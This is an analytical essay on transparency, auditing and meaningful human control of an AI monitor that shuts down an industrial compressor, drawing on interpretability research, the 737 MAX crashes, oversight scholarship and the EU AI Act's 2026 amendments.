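Plants already rely on people whose reasoning nobody can inspect. An experienced operator may stop a compressor because it "sounds wrong" and be unable to explain further. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that demanding more of software than of people is a double standard. People often misidentify their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Their listeners usually accept a short explanation based on beliefs and goals, without asking what happened in the brain. Zerilli and colleagues would hold AI to the same standard, expecting a useful statement of reasons but not a description of its internal workings.

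Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi's team suggests people demand less of human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand them.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. Hill disputes the second, arguing that human opacity is fairly stable and uniform because people share a long evolutionary history and similar surroundings. AI systems change quickly and come from very different data and goals, so experience with one is a weaker guide to the next. A supervisor who has worked with 50 operators has a fair idea of how a tired one makes mistakes, but she has no comparable experience of a model that the vendor retrained last month.

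This difference matters more when many machines run the same software. Fifty operators will make somewhat different mistakes, but an error in how one model interprets a pattern will recur on all 1,000 compressors that run it whenever that pattern appears.

Being able to question people is a less clear advantage. A supervisor can ask an operator what he would do if a gauge froze, and can ask follow-up questions, but the operator's answer may not match what he does on a night shift. An engineer can freeze the gauge's reading in recorded data and see what the model does. She can then repeat the test with a single reading changed, which she couldn't do with an operator's shift.

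An operator also has a reason to take care, because he can lose his job or be hurt in an explosion. Rudin notes that companies profiting from opaque models, by contrast, are not necessarily responsible for the quality of individual predictions. A contract can make the vendor pay for some failures, which changes the vendor's incentives but doesn't make the model easier to follow.

The double-standard argument therefore counts against disqualifying a model merely for being opaque, but it doesn't show that a plant should trust a model with a good record to act alone. Plants don't trust even their best operators that far. The relay shuts off the motor at 107°C whatever the operator thinks, so treating the AI like a human expert would mean keeping the relay.

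### What access to the model would add

Testers can gather more evidence about even an opaque model if they are allowed to examine its internal numbers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What the tester gets | Possible use on the compressor monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Replay recordings and count misses |
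| Grey-box | Some internal information | Investigate scores just under the threshold |
| White-box | All weights and internal values | Search for weak spots, attempt proofs |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Find out whether every training failure happened in winter |

Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee how a black-box system will behave. For example, using failure counts to judge reliability means assuming that the test cases are representative.

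White-box access lets a tester search deliberately for dangerous combinations of small sensor errors, instead of trying thousands at random. The tester can use the *gradient*, which lists how much the score would change for a tiny change in each input. Suppose the score is 0.85, just above the shutdown threshold of 0.8, and the gradient shows that it falls by 0.01 for each degree the temperature reading drops and by 0.03 for each millimetre per second the vibration reading drops. If the thermometer could read 2°C low and the vibration probe 1.5 millimetres per second low, the score could fall by about 0.065, to 0.785, and the screen would show "run".

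If the model has 20 inputs, a tester could estimate the gradient from outside in 21 runs. If it reads 10,000 raw vibration samples, the tester needs 10,001 runs for each step of the search, which takes about 17 minutes at a tenth of a second per run. A tester who has the weights can compute the whole gradient in a single backward pass.

A gradient describes only the neighbourhood of one input. *Formal verification* tries to prove a statement about every input in a range. Consider a very small network that reads temperature T and vibration V, each scaled from 0 to 1:

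score = (T + V)/2 − ½ max(0, T − V)

The engineer wants a proof that the screen shows "shut down" whenever both readings are at least 0.85. A quick method takes the worst value of each part of the score separately. The average is at least 0.85, and the subtracted part is at most ½ × 0.15 = 0.075, so the score is at least 0.775. This bound is below the 0.8 the proof needs, but the two worst values cannot occur together, because the average is 0.85 only if both readings are 0.85, and then nothing is subtracted.

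A more exact method is to consider two cases. If T is no greater than V, the subtracted part is zero and the score is at least 0.85. If T is greater than V, the score equals V, which is also at least 0.85. The statement is therefore true for every pair of readings in the range, including those nobody has tested.

Larger networks are harder to verify because each "max" can double the number of cases, so fifty of them could produce about a quadrillion. Verification programs rule out many cases early, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

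A proof also covers only the statement that someone chose to prove. This network gives a score of 0 when T is 1 and V is 0, so it would let a very hot bearing run as long as it did not vibrate. The proof above is correct but does not address this behavior. It also cannot establish that the readings are accurate or that a high score means a damaged bearing.

*Interpretability* researchers look for meaning in a network's internal values. One tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a fact from those values. If a probe cannot recover the season from the compressor monitor's internal values, this is some evidence that the monitor has not learned a winter rule. If the probe succeeds, the monitor may still not be using the information, so the tester would have to alter those values and see whether the score changes. In 2024, Casper and colleagues called such methods imperfect and said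 that analysing large networks thoroughly was an open challenge. A compressor monitor is far smaller than a language model, which should make the analysis easier, but even a small network may not compute with concepts that people recognise.

Few plant engineers could do this work themselves, but they could hire a specialist. Casper and colleagues suggest that vendors protect the model by having auditors run tests through software connections that don't let them copy the weights, or in a secure room at the developer's site. The engineer would write the statement to prove, such as "above 107°C the output is always 'shut down'", because she knows which conditions are dangerous. She can also use outside-the-box access directly, since reading a list of the machines and failures in the training data takes no knowledge of neural networks.

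*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system and works regardless of how the system is built. White-box tests do not replace black-box tests, because a proof about a model's weights will not show that an electrician has swapped two temperature cables.

### Do readable models match opaque ones on plant data?

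Rudin's third premise, that readable models lose little accuracy, has some support from industrial data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and correcting these improved predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. The team's most accurate models used a small number of meaningful features.

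This is her own account of an older project. When hazards are rare, two models whose overall accuracy differs by 1 per cent could still differ completely in how many hazards they catch.

The grid records also suited readable models because each entry already meant something to an engineer, whereas a single sample of a vibration signal means little by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages with images, and raw vibration may be a similar case. The choice of model then depends largely on whether software can condense the signal into features without losing the early signs of damage. If it can, a short list of rules may do nearly as well as a network. A pattern too faint for any known feature to capture would favour the opaque model.

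Rudin proposes that anyone introducing an opaque model should have to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. An engineer can put this requirement in a purchase specification and run both models on her withheld recordings. With only 12 failures, each miss changes the detection rate by about 8 percentage points, so she could not confirm a small advantage for either model. But if the opaque model shows no measurable advantage, she has little reason to accept its opacity. The interpretable model may cost more to develop because it takes expertise in both the machine and the mathematics.

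### Seeing into the automation, or through it

Operators' needs differ from engineers' because operators must act within minutes. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes two opposite meanings of "transparency" in control-room design. *Seeing into* automation means the display shows its goals, activities and inner workings. *Seeing through* it means the automation is so unobtrusive that operators feel they are dealing directly with the process, as if looking through a clean window.

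Electronic stability control in cars works well without the driver having to attend to it. It corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and drivers would gain little from a display of its calculations.

Boeing took the same approach with MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing assumed that pilots would never need to intervene, and left MCAS out of their transition training and the flight manual. On two flights, a faulty sensor falsely reported a steep climb. The pilots fought a system they had no way to understand, and both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

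Displays that show operators more of the automation's workings do not reliably help. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the US military's framework for such displays, which is the leading one. The displays sometimes improved performance, but their effects on workload and situational awareness were mostly weak, inconsistent or absent. Too much information can also overload operators and distract them from the process.

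For the compressor, a reasonable display would keep the bearing temperature and vibration trends in view, with the monitor's output beside them. It would also show when the monitor's data arrived, whether two sensors disagree, and whether the monitor is about to send a command. An operator can act on a warning that two sensors disagree without knowing the monitor's weights.

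## When does an operator have meaningful control over an automated decision?

A good display can show the compressor's operator that two sensors disagree, but he also needs time to act on the warning and a button that works. *Meaningful human control* requires that an automated system respond to human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a person who understands it well enough to be responsible for them. An operator can be present, and even press the button, without having this control.

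### From weapons to industry

The phrase "meaningful control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. It added that letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The government had meanwhile promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British organisation working to prevent harm from weapons, examined what that promise meant. It argued that setting a mission's parameters could not be enough, because someone always sets some of them. For each attack, it called for a person to have adequate information, take a positive action to start the attack, and be accountable for the result.

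Article 36 (2016) later based this demand on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding the situation, has no real control. Both cases fall short of "meaningful" control, and governments still have to define how much control is enough. The paper also argued that control weakens as a system operates for longer or over a larger area, because its users are less able to predict what it will encounter.

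*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were shortening "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". The shorter phrase could refer to control over a weapon, its critical functions or a single attack. In a plant, "control over the monitor" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean control over each shutdown, the threshold or the decision to install the monitor.

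*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that meaningful human control became central to UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and has since spread to driving, medicine and the courts, though it still has no agreed definition. Its purpose in civilian use is much the same as in weapons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes such control as a way to avoid responsibility gaps, in which a system causes harm and no one is morally responsible.

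### Tracking and tracing

The most influential definition comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a philosophical theory of responsibility, under which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They adapted these two requirements to systems made up of people, software and equipment.

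The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For the compressor, those facts include the state of the bearing. A monitor that meets the condition would show "shut down" if the bearing were failing and "run" if it were sound. The broken monitor that always displays "run" fails the condition, although it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. So does a model that responds to cold air instead of damage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background.

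A system that responds to reasons must do more than detect damage. Suppose a technician enters the compressor's enclosure to look for a gas leak. The crew has a strong reason to stop the machine, but a monitor that reads only vibration, temperature and pressure cannot respond to that reason. The system as a whole can still respond if the operator is free to stop the compressor or a switch on the enclosure door cuts the power.

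The definition does not specify whose reasons count. If a manager raises the monitor's threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 to avoid lost production, the system responds to the manager's reasons but misses more failing bearings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. A site must therefore decide which reasons take priority before it can check whether the monitor responds to them.

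The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person does not have to be in control at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive.

The same reasoning gives users a duty to check a system before they depend on it. A pilot who skips the checks may be responsible if the aircraft then prevents him from avoiding a collision. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if he could not have discovered the flaw, the responsibility is theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. By this standard, a vendor who refuses to let the compressor's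 engineer test the monitor on recorded faults bears more responsibility for the faults it misses.

Tracing fails if nobody both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. For example, the vendor's programmers may know that the monitor is weak during cold starts but assume that the site will deal with it. The site's engineer may accept responsibility for the monitor but believe that it works in all conditions. A contract can help by requiring the vendor to report known weaknesses to a named engineer, who either signs to accept them or refuses the product.

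### Four conditions for the person on shift

Tracing may lead to an engineer who is asleep at home when the alarm sounds. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what the person overseeing a system needs in order to reduce its risks. They give four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can change what the system does or what results from it.
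- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would help.
- *Self-control*: the person can choose an action and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk.

On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and someone who also has fitting intentions is an effective overseer.

An operator whose stop button has a broken wire lacks causal power, and Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a "pseudo-option". An operator may lack self-control if he has not slept, or if his work is too dull for anyone to keep paying attention to. Office procedure can also weaken an operator's intentions, since he may let a doubtful output stand if he has to file a report every time he overrides the software.

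An operator can have enough epistemic access without knowing any of the monitor's weights, provided he can tell that the bearing is in danger and that stopping the machine will help. Effective oversight of an opaque monitor is therefore possible, but only if he can learn these things from another source. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because that depends on the setting.

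The drone oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) gives these conditions some support. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. The experiment measured participants' perceptions, so a site could not use these results to show that an operator actually had control.

### Three versions of the compressor monitor

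Suppose the monitor only advises. It shows "run" or "shut down", and the operator decides whether to press the stop button. He can stop the machine, but if he has only the word on the screen, he cannot tell a right "run" from a wrong one. If a technician's portable meter reads 9 millimetres per second, up from 3 last month, the operator has a reason to stop the machine whatever the monitor shows. The meter gives him independent knowledge of any hazard it can register, but not of an early fault that only the model can detect.

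The operator's intentions also depend on how managers respond to his decisions. If they question every stop that the monitor did not recommend, but never question a decision to keep running, he has a motive to wait for one more reading before stopping.

Now suppose the monitor stops the compressor 30 seconds after "shut down" appears, unless the operator cancels the command. This veto doesn't help when the monitor wrongly shows "run", because there is no command to cancel. The operator can use it to prevent a needless stop, but can also block a necessary one. In the earlier example of 100,000 checks, only 99 of 2,097 alarms were real. An operator who habitually cancelled every shutdown would prevent 1,998 needless stops and block all 99 necessary ones.

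Thirty seconds is also too short to use the portable meter, because a technician may need ten minutes to reach the machine. Suppose the operator takes 8 seconds to notice the alarm and get to the screen, 15 to find the vibration trend and 5 to decide. He has 2 seconds left, and a second alarm would use them up. Sterz and colleagues note that having only a few seconds to respond can leave a person without the knowledge they need, and having even less time can also leave them without the power to intervene. If a permanently installed second probe showed its reading beside the countdown, finding the evidence might take 3 seconds, leaving the operator 14.

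What happens when nobody responds matters as much as the length of the countdown. Here the compressor stops, which is safe. If the software instead raised the compressor's speed unless someone objected, an operator who was out of the room would allow the more dangerous action.

Finally, suppose the monitor acts alone. It stops, restarts and changes the speed of the compressor within limits set by the engineer, and the operator learns of each decision afterwards. He lacks the power and knowledge to oversee individual decisions. The engineer may still have control through her limits if she understood what the software could do within them. A relay with its own temperature sensor keeps the bearing from overheating, as she intended, even when nobody is watching. But none of her limits covers a cracked shaft that fails while the bearing is cool.

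| Version | What is most likely to fail | What an independent measurement restores | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | The operator's knowledge | Knowledge of hazards that the second instrument registers | Knowledge of faults that only the model detects |
| Acts unless vetoed within 30 seconds | The operator's knowledge, for lack of time | Knowledge, if the reading is already on the screen | A veto that works on a wrong "run" |
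| Acts alone within limits | The operator's power and knowledge | The engineer's power over the measured hazard, through the relay | The operator's control over each decision |

A separate stop button wired directly to the motor would give the operator of the autonomous version some control back. He could end the run if he heard the machine grinding, though he could not oversee each change of speed.

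### The 737 MAX

Boeing made pilots the safeguard against MCAS, a function it had not told them about. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle at which the wing meets the air, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The Lion Air crash in Indonesia in October 2018 and a second crash in Ethiopia five months later killed 346 people, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which followed an 18-month investigation.

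The design depended on pilots reacting quickly. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed response time as three seconds, while the House committee gave it as four. But Business Jet Traveler, citing the committee's findings, reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator. Boeing did not share that result with the regulator or its customers.

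Simulator tests had also left out some of what pilots would face. According to the San Francisco radio station KALW (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had not evaluated how several alerts at once might affect pilots' choice of procedure. The board's chairman said the pilots had reacted differently from what Boeing and the US aviation regulator (FAA) expected, though the NTSB added that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

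The aircraft was supposed to have a cross-check, an alert that came on when its angle sensors disagreed, but Business Jet Traveler reports that it did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet. Even with a working alert, an uninformed crew would have learned only that a sensor was probably wrong, not that software was using that sensor to push the nose down. An independent measurement restores control only if people know which automated action depends on it.

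The Lion Air crew also lacked information that should have been in the aircraft's log. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists some of the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report, including that the log did not mention a continuous stall warning or the checklist used in response. In a plant, the equivalent would be a night shift that cancels three shutdowns and does not tell the morning shift.

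The compressor's engineer can avoid Boeing's mistake about timing by running the countdown in a simulator, with other alarms sounding, and recording how long each of her operators takes to find the evidence and decide. An operator who needs 40 seconds has no effective veto, even if the procedure names him as the person in charge.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the operator closest to it can take the blame despite having had limited control. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

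One of Elish's main cases is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse when they cut the water supply. But she objects that this account directs attention away from people who had more control over the conditions. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that workers were clearing when the accident began, and had chosen to keep the reactor running. Designers had built a control room with no direct reading of the coolant level, which the crew most needed to know.

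Elish's cases show how the wrong person can be blamed, but not how often this happens. Some operators deserve blame. Suppose a site rule requires the crew to stop the compressor when the portable meter reads above 7, the meter reads 9, and a rested operator keeps the machine running to meet a production target. He had the power and the knowledge to prevent the resulting damage. An operator who failed to sort out a dozen alarms within 30 seconds had neither in any useful sense. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out can therefore help an investigator tell fair accusations from unfair ones.

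The four conditions are more useful before an accident. If a vendor's contract states that the operator remains responsible for every decision, the engineer can check each decision the monitor makes against the conditions and strike out that statement for any decision where the operator does not meet them.

### Oversight on paper

Rules that require human oversight can make a poor system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that the policies require. Second, because the policies assume they can, agencies may adopt faulty algorithms with a false sense of security and shift the blame for errors onto junior staff.

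Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit this justification for public review and approval. He does not recommend removing people from the decision. His examples are mostly decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where it can be hard to agree on what counts as an error. A plant can more easily collect evidence that oversight works because it can stage faults with known answers. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that its crews catch at least nine in ten wrong outputs, it would need them to catch 29 in a row in a simulator. Crews who know they are being tested will probably do better than on a quiet night, so the engineer should spread the staged errors over many ordinary-looking sessions.

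In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its careless use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. The phrase mixes two meanings of "loop". In a control loop, information comes in from sensors and commands go back to the machine, but keeping a colleague in the loop only means keeping them informed. A vendor can use the phrase in either sense, so a buyer may assume that the operator can intervene when the operator can only watch.

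Wilson and colleagues argue that most AI decision systems, such as those that screen people, have no loop of the first kind. Their objection to the metaphor is weaker for a compressor, which has sensors, a controller and a motor it controls. But their questions are still useful to a buyer: what can the person see, when can they intervene, does the intervention change anything, and has anyone measured its effect?

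Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it otherwise. A veto that improves decisions with a mediocre monitor could therefore make them worse after the site buys a better one.

### Control set in advance

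A person can also exercise control before the event, by choosing limits, equipment and procedures. For some hazards, this is the only kind of control possible. Requiring an operator to approve each compressor stop, for example, could ruin the bearing. At the heating rate and stopping time assumed earlier, a relay that waited 28 seconds for approval after the bearing reached 107°C could let it reach 155°C, 25 degrees above the point of damage.

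Some scholars of autonomous weapons hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others reply that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper procedures when they choose to deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the latter that a person can exercise control well before an attack, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge the weapon's reliability, its resistance to tampering, the surroundings and the training of its operators all at once, and an official duty to understand the system does not ensure that anyone does.

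Their account also allows people to gain control by changing the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane. For the compressor, locking the enclosure whenever the machine runs would remove the need for the monitor to respond to a person inside.

These arguments only partly answer Article 36's objection. Limits set in advance are adequate for hazards that the engineer foresaw and can measure, in conditions like those she had in mind. As with long-running weapons, the limits become less adequate as conditions change, in this case the gas, the bearings and the software. If the engineer leaves and her successor doesn't know why she chose a limit of 107°C, the relay still works as before, but the tracing condition may no longer be met. A site can guard against this by recording the reasons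 for each limit and having the new engineer repeat the calculation before taking over.

### How practitioners assign oversight

Recent interviews suggest that organisations divide authority between people and AI in different ways. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, including some from energy, automotive and aviation. Most of the discussion was about AI that helps to write software, so it bears only indirectly on plant control. One practitioner described such AI as "a genius junior engineer" whose work needs constant checking. In a government ministry, 94 per cent of staff used generative AI daily while the policies for it were still being written.

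Bosch and colleagues treat how much authority an organisation gives AI and how its people oversee it as separate choices. They propose that giving AI too much authority for the available safeguards creates danger, while giving it too little creates needless work. By this reasoning, a monitor that only advises may need less protection than one that acts alone, and a site should not treat full autonomy as a goal for every plant. The hypothesis is plausible, but it is drawn from interviews, and the team leaves testing it to later studies.

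In the workshop study *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three specialists in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI that graded students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrate on borderline cases, or pick answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

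Checking borderline cases is like sending a technician to the compressor when the score falls just below the threshold. Choosing enjoyable cases may keep people motivated, but gives them no particular reason to find dangerous errors. The workshops explored what participants wanted from an interface but did not measure how many more mistakes they would catch with it. Grading also differs greatly from shift work in a control room.

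The participants' first requirement was a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks. If the compressor's operator were told to compare the second vibration probe with the monitor at the start of each shift, and to stop the machine if the probe reads above 7, he would know what to check, when to check it, and what he has the authority to do. Telling him to "oversee the monitor" would not meet the requirement.

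## What do regulators and standards require?

At the end of 2026, most of the rules that address AI in plants are voluntary, in draft or not yet in force. A site can choose to give its operator a second probe and a clear task, but outside rules can make such protections compulsory and can make a vendor hand over evidence that the site could not otherwise get.

### The joint guidance of nine agencies

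The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies specifically covers industrial control systems. Under its disclaimer, every action in it is voluntary and existing legal duties are unchanged. The nine are cybersecurity, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies rather than safety regulators, which may be why their advice is more detailed on network security than on shutdown systems.

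The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants because they can produce plausible but false information. They say other kinds of AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. This milder warning applies to a small predictive model like the compressor monitor.

The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. That advice suits an AI that starts a machine or raises its speed, but it suits an emergency stop less well because approval takes time.

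CISA and its partners advise operators to request clear documentation of how an AI reached its output, and plants to explore interpretable models where possible. But they also call it an open question whether explanation tools, which exist mainly to help developers, would be adequate for industrial use. That caution is justified, because SHAP bars reveal little about a model's rule. Their advice to check outputs against alternative sensors applies whether or not explanation tools prove adequate.

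Operators have to get any access to the vendor's information through the contract. CISA also suggests that buyers find out where the vendor hosts its models, whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and what the vendor may do with the plant's data. The contract should also specify when AI features can be switched off and give the operator control of the switch, so that a night crew can disable a feature without the vendor.

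An off switch is useful only if the plant can run without the AI. The agencies therefore ask for a way to return each process to conventional automation or manual control. The compressor's engineer could test this during a planned stop by switching the monitor off and checking that the relay still trips, the vibration trend still appears on the screen, and the crew knows what to do.

Voluntary guidance gives a buyer no power to insist on any of this. A large refinery can probably negotiate these terms, while a small plant buying one monitor may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

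### Which plant systems does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties apply only to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. It distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it. For the compressor monitor, the provider is normally the vendor and the deployer is normally the plant owner.

An industrial system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers and that needs a third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use, which includes safety components in the supply of gas, water, heating and electricity. A monitor on a gas-supply pipeline could therefore qualify through Annex III, while the same monitor inside a refinery would probably have to qualify through product law.

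In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties and changed their scope. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems that qualify through product law. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

They also narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used solely to assist users, optimise performance or automate work for non-safety purposes do not qualify. However, a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the vendor calls it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*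 (2026), which summarises the changes, includes the same condition in its description of the exemption.

Under this definition, keeping the relay and old alarms could undermine the engineer's legal claim to information about the monitor. If the vendor sells the monitor as a maintenance aid, it could argue that a failed monitor endangers nobody, because the other protections would still act. If a regulator accepted that argument, the monitor would not be high-risk, and the engineer would lose her claim. The argument is weaker for hazards that only the monitor can detect, such as a cracked shaft.

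### Older products and machinery

Many systems will be exempt from the new duties because of their age. The Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Council's print of the same regulation, extends this exemption to every unit of the same type and model. A vendor that sells its first monitor in November 2027, before the Annex III rules apply, can therefore go on selling identical monitors for years without meeting those rules.

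A vendor may retrain a learned model every three months, and neither the article nor the recital specifies whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. An engineer buying in 2027 could avoid this uncertainty by writing the Act's information duties into the contract.

A compressor is also a machine, and under the 2026 amendments most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI systems that are high-risk because of machinery law. Instead, the European Parliament and Council require the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the Act's design requirements, including transparency and human oversight, and its rules on quality management, providers' logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

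Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, is not on that list. The vendor of an AI safety component for a machine will therefore still have to provide instructions and design it for oversight, but the amendments do not carry over the plant's duties to monitor the system and keep logs. Workplace safety law may impose similar duties. A pipeline compressor might fall under both machinery law and Annex III, so its engineer should ask the vendor to state in writing which classification it used.

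### What the vendor must tell the plant

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that include certain minimum information. These instructions would be a useful start for the compressor's engineer, but they would not give her everything she needs to test the monitor.

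| The instructions must include | What the engineer might learn | What she would still have to request |
|---|---|---|
| The accuracy found in testing, with its metrics | The monitor is 98 per cent accurate | The miss rate, and how many real failures it rests on |
| Known circumstances that affect accuracy | It does worse during cold starts | Results for her own gas and bearings |
| Changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance | The vendor will retrain the model | A right to postpone an update and run it in shadow first |
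| Maintenance needs and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret logs | How to store each output with its time | Recordings of the faults that the monitor missed |

Article 13 does not prescribe which accuracy metrics to report, so a provider could truthfully report 99.9 per cent accuracy for the broken monitor that always displays "run". The provider must also disclose known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks, so it could not lawfully omit that defect if it were aware of it. But a provider can disclose only the weaknesses it knows about or could have foreseen.

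Article 13 requires less explanation than its title, which begins with "Transparency", might suggest. The provider must describe the system's ability to give information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", and must give details about the training data only "when appropriate". An engineer who asks whether every failure in the training set happened in winter might get an answer under the training data clause, but a vendor could dispute that the information is appropriate. Article 13 does not entitle her to the weights or to run her own tests before purchase.

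### A stronger right for plants that change the system

The 2026 amendments created a stronger right of access, though few plants will want to qualify for it. Under the Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the purpose of an existing system. This could happen if the plant bought the monitor as a maintenance aid and then wired its output to stop the compressor.

The original vendor must then cooperate with the new provider. According to the European Parliament and Council, this includes supplying technical documentation, reporting known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing and validation. A vendor that refuses can face a fine. The engineer could demand almost everything she needs to test the monitor properly.

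This places a heavy burden on the plant, which takes on the provider's legal duties, including the conformity assessment. A vendor can also avoid the obligation to provide information by clearly stating that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The engineer should check for such a statement before she connects the monitor to the motor. If she finds one, her rights to information depend on what she can negotiate.

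The amendments also require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers of models and components, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs. This helps the monitor's vendor if it built the monitor on another company's model. The plant is not a party to that agreement, so it should ask the vendor to pass on any information relevant to the monitor's failures.

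### Human oversight and the plant's own duties

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to make effective human oversight possible. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

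These abilities resemble the power and knowledge that philosophers say an effective overseer needs. But Article 14 does not require a second source of evidence. An operator could know that the monitor sometimes misses failing bearings, know about automation bias, and have a working stop button, and still have no way to tell that tonight's "run" decision is wrong.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, sets out the plant's duties as a deployer. A deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. On the compressor, a replacement probe that reads 10 per cent low would be the plant's responsibility as well as the vendor's. An employer must also inform affected workers and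 their representatives before using such a system at work.

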